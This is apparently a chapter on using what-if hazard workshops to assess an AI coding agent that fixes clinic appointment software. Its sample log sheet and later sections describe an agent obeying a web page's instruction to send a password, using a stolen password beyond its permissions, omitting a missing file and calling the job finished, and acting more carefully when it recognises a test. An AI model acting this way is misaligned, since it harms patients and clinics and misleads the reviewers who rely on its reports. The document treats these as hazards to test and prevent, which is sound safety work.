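But these parts are less separate than pipes and tanks. The model receives its instructions, the files it opens and its saved notes as text, so it can treat a sentence in a file as an instruction. The list of parts can also change during a job, because an agent may write a new script, install somebody else's software or, in some products, start another agent.

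The team also learns less from an agent's statement of purpose than from a machine's. A faulty petrol pump may deliver too much or too little petrol, but a faulty agent may do something outside its purpose, such as editing the delivery records. *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), covers a workshop on medical products based on language models and warns that the manufacturer's intent "does not always determine the LLM's output", especially without guardrails.

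### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a company sells appointment software to clinics and uses an agent to fix small bugs. A developer gives the agent a ticket, a written description of a bug. The agent reads the code, edits it and runs tests in a sandbox, an environment separate from the live system. It then submits the change with a summary, and a developer reviews both before the company releases anything. The agent also keeps a file of notes for later jobs. The ticket in this example describes appointment reminders that arrive an hour late after the clocks change.

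The safety team could divide this system in at least three ways:

| Division | Sections | A hazard it brings out | A hazard it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| By interface | Tickets, code, tools, permissions, memory, people | A web page contains an instruction that the agent follows | Several permitted actions combine to cause harm |
| By task step | Read the ticket, explore the code, edit, test, report | The agent tests an old version of the code | The agent does something that isn't one of the steps |
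| By stage of life | Selection, set-up, daily use, model update, retirement | A new model responds differently to the old instructions | A small mistake spoils one job |

If the team reviews one interface at a time, it may approve each permission and overlook what the permissions allow in combination. Reading a settings file is harmless, and so is posting a comment on a ticket, but together they let the agent publish a password. With six interfaces, the team could check all 15 pairs, but there are also 20 groups of three, and the order of the actions may matter.

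Dividing the work by task step is the most natural choice for developers, who already think of a bug fix this way. But the team may not consider anything that isn't on the step diagram, which was also the weakness of the London clinic's diagram. For example, the agent might tidy up unrelated files, rely on an outdated note from last week's job, or go back several steps after a test fails. Dividing by function works better for ships, because a ship has to avoid collisions no matter who or what is steering. DNV's framework for assessing autonomous ships includes a model of the ship's mission and a tree of its functions.

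Dividing the study by stage of the agent's life makes the team think about the months before and after a job. Someone might ask whether the agent's account will stay open after the company switches to another product. But nearly all the individual jobs fall within a single section, "daily use."

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues against analysing the model, its developers and its users separately. It treats safety as an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system rather than any one part, and uses STPA for this reason. A SWIFT team could apply the same idea with little extra work by treating the agent and the people around it as one section. At the end, the team could check whether any of the three divisions suggests another question.

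### Ten categories for a coding agent

The team still needs a prompt list. Most of the ten original categories have a fairly natural equivalent:

| Original category | Equivalent for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Material problems | Unclear tickets, outdated documents, messy code |
| External effects or influences | Attackers, and changes to outside software |
| Operating errors and other human factors | Mistakes by people who assign or review the work |
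| Analytical or sampling errors | Faulty evaluations, such as tests that pass when they shouldn't |
| Equipment or instrumentation malfunction | The model's own mistakes |
| Process upsets of unspecified origin | Unexplained changes in the agent's behaviour |
| Utility failures | Tool failures, such as missing files or lost connections |
| Integrity failure or loss of containment | Access beyond the sandbox or the agent's permissions |
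| Emergency operations | Stopping the agent and undoing its work |
| Environmental release | Faulty code or private data reaching people outside the company |

The facilitator can find material for the checklist in work on other agents. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes instructions for judging whether an agent's actions are risky. In one example, an agent finds several contacts with the right name and picks one without checking. In another, it deletes files without finding out whether they matter. A coding team could adapt the first example by asking, "What if two functions have similar names and the agent edits the wrong one?" For questions about deliberate attacks, the facilitator can use the MITRE ATLAS Matrix, a catalogue of tactics for attacking AI systems, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions.

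Seven people might take part: a facilitator, a recorder, two developers who use the agent, an engineer who maintains the test system, a security specialist and somebody from customer support. An invented log sheet could include these rows:

| Category | What if | Consequences | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear inputs | The ticket doesn't mention that clinics in two countries change their clocks on different dates | Reminders are right in one country and wrong in the other | A developer reviews the change | Have the agent list its assumptions for the developer to confirm |
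| Outside influences | A web page tells the agent to send a password to a stranger | The stranger gets into clinic records | The sandbox blocks some websites | Keep real passwords out of the sandbox and allow only approved websites |
| Human factors | The reviewer reads the summary but not the code | A faulty change goes live | Billing code needs a second reviewer | Limit the size of each change |
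| Faulty evaluations | Every test uses a date in January | The tests pass even if the bug is still there | None | Require a test that fails before the fix and passes after it |
| Unexplained changes | The agent starts making much larger edits than before | Reviewers can't keep up | None | Track the size of edits and pause the agent after a sudden rise |
| Tool failures | A file that the agent needs is missing | The agent can't finish and a developer loses an hour | The agent reports the problem | None |
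| Loss of containment | The agent finds an employee's password in an old file and uses it | It changes a system outside its permissions | Written instructions forbid this | Find and remove stored passwords |
| Emergency operations | Somebody stops the agent after it has edited 10 of 30 files | A later job starts from half-finished code | Older versions remain available | Discard unfinished work automatically |

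Several of these recommendations would help whatever the model does. If the old file contains no password, the company doesn't have to predict whether the agent would use it. The recommendation about assumptions is weaker because it depends on the agent listing the right ones. It could also fail as the added steps at Würzburg did, if busy developers confirmed the list without reading it.

All the rows concern something going wrong, so the team should also ask what harm the agent could cause when it works correctly. The team could use the Futures Wheel, a forecasting exercise that Govers and colleagues adapted for their workshops on AI impacts. Participants write down the AI use as though it had become mainstream, then ask what would happen next and what would follow from that. At the appointment company, the agent might fix most small bugs reliably. New developers would then get less practice,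 and in a few years the company might have nobody able to review the agent's harder changes. Staff at the Stockholm hospital had a similar worry about junior radiologists.

### Comparing the log sheet with mistakes that agents make

The team can check its log sheet against mistakes that researchers have described in other agents. The sheet covers only one of the two examples from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. An agent that picks one of several matching contacts is guessing what the user meant, which the row on unclear inputs covers. No row covers an agent that deletes files without checking whether they matter. The category for the model's own mistakes should have led the team to consider this, but none of the eight rows comes from that category. The comparison is fair only if the facilitator hasn't already put the same examples in the checklist.

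The row on tool failures has a different weakness. The team thought of the missing file, but the only safeguard it recorded was the agent's own report. If the agent leaves the missing file out of its summary, that safeguard fails and the developer may believe the job is finished.

The category "equipment or instrumentation malfunction" should have led the team to the missing report, because it covers misleading gauges as well as broken machines. The agent's summary is the closest thing the developer has to a gauge. A team that translates the category as "the model's own mistakes" leaves out instruments and is less likely to ask, "What if the summary is wrong?"

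Both gaps are much easier to see once somebody has pointed them out. Beforehand, a team would have had dozens of tool failures to consider, including slow servers, full disks and expired licences, and no particular reason to focus on a missing file. Suokas and Pyy's assessors also had the benefit of hindsight when they judged which causes of Finnish accidents a safety study would have identified.

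Several companies could run a fairer test by sealing their log sheets before a new model comes out. Somebody who had not attended the workshops would then compare the sheets with the developer's report on the model. Even this test would probably make the method look better than it is, because a developer can report only behaviour that somebody there thought to test for. Behaviour that nobody thought of would be missing from both documents, so the comparison would not count it as a miss.

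Even when the log sheet includes the right hazard, it doesn't show how often the agent would cause it. "Loss of containment" leads a team almost directly to the stray password. But the row would look the same for a model that would use the password in one job out of three as for one that would use it in one job out of 100.

### What the method has in its favour

The best reason to use what-if questions on an agent is that a team can start without nodes. The team needs to know what the agent has access to and who relies on its work, but not what the layers do. The Stockholm hospital's staff found the hazard of the overlooked note this way, by thinking about the second radiologist's job and what would happen when nobody did it.

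A team can also record a hazard without knowing its cause. Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, lists sudden braking in its risk log for driverless buses. One cause is "ghost detection", in which the bus reacts to an object that isn't there. The company doesn't have to know why this happens to see that a driver behind might hit the bus, or grow impatient and overtake dangerously. It proposed signs to warn other road users, though these don't stop the braking. People who don't know why a system malfunctions can often limit the harm but will find it harder to fix the fault.

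A what-if study takes little time, which is especially useful for AI because the model may change several times a year. MHRA notes that frequent updates make it harder to keep an up-to-date understanding of a product's safety. If seven people met for two hours after each release, a session would take 14 person-hours, and twelve sessions would take 168. The Würzburg team spent around 100 hours on a single update of its FMEA, and the preparation took about as long again. The comparison is rough because the two systems are very different, but few companies would repeat the Würzburg exercise every month.

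A repeat session can't safely be limited to what has changed, as ExxonMobil's Delta HAZOPs at Fawley were. An oil refinery has a record of which valves it has replaced. A company that receives a new model may get a description of its abilities and some test scores, but nobody can give the company a complete list of the differences in behaviour. It would have to repeat all its old questions and then ask for new ones. This is still quick if the recorder has kept the list of questions.

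### Where the team runs out of knowledge

However, a what-if team can find only the hazards its members can think of. Wegener and colleagues write that a risk analysis done without much clinical experience "relies on imagination". Their team used FMEA, a more laborious method, and still didn't foresee the frozen outline. A SWIFT team with two hours would probably have missed it too.

The problem may be worse for hazards that don't look like failures. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among the hazards typically harder to identify. It recommends creative group discussion with techniques based on HAZOP. Yet people at the Stockholm hospital raised automation bias after very little prompting. By then it was a well-known concern about medical AI, so they may have remembered it from elsewhere. Thinking of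 a hazard that nobody has written about would be much harder.

It is also hard to detect what the team left out. For the ship-to-ship fuel transfer, an auditor could at least read accident reports from other ships. A new model has no accident record on the day it comes out. An auditor could use reports about earlier models, but these would help least with behaviour that is new.

SWIFT has a further problem with AI that it seldom has with machinery, which is that the team may not know the answers to its own questions. Everybody at the fuel-transfer meeting knew that fuel would spray out of a ruptured hose. If a file is missing, a coding agent might:

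- stop and say so
- look for a copy elsewhere
- write a replacement from scratch
- delete the feature that needs the file
- describe the job as finished

A developer who has used the agent for a year may say with confidence that it stops and reports the problem. That could be correct for the current model but wrong for the next. The consequences column then contains a guess that a manager reading the log sheet can't distinguish from entries based on solid knowledge. STPA and aspect-oriented analysis have the same problem, because their users also have to say what the model would do.

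### Turning questions into tests

A team that doesn't know an answer can write "unknown" on the log sheet and then find out. In a project on autonomous ships, the Swedish research institute RISE used a method that began with experts identifying hazards and then moved to simulators. The same approach should be cheaper for software because it doesn't require building a simulated ship's bridge.

To test the missing-file case, the appointment company could remove a necessary file from each of 50 old tickets and count how many of the agent's summaries mention that the file is missing. Even if all 50 did, the agent might not always report the problem. If it failed to do so in 5.8% of such jobs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent trials. To lower that upper limit on the failure rate from 5.8% to 1%, the company would need about 300 trials without a failure.

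Somebody also has to decide which results matter. The instructions in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* distinguish a risky action from a likely harm. An agent that deletes files without checking them has done something risky, but the likelihood of harm depends on how likely the files were to be important. If the company counts only the tests that ended badly, it will miss those in which the agent was careless but happened to cause no harm.

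The larger difficulty is that a model may be more careful when it recognises a test than it is in ordinary work. Made-up customer names or an obvious trap could reveal the test.

The effect could be large. Suppose an agent hides an obstacle in 1% of jobs that it treats as tests and in 10% of jobs that it treats as real. If it treats nine out of ten tests as tests, the company will measure a rate of 1.9%. If it treats only one in ten real jobs as a test, the true rate in daily use will be 9.1%, nearly five times as high.

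The company can reduce this problem by using its own code and real tickets, which look less like a test than artificial puzzles do. It can also check the agent's ordinary work, which doesn't require disguising a test. The sandbox records every command, so an engineer could search for jobs in which a file was missing and see whether the summaries mentioned it. But by then the agent is already in use, and the company shouldn't wait until then to find out whether it will use a stolen password. For the most dangerous questions, the company has to rely on staged tests or make the action impossible.

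The tests and the records help only with questions that someone has asked. An engineer who searches for missing files will find them, but won't learn whether the agent has also been adding its own notes to patients' reminders unless someone thinks to check for that.
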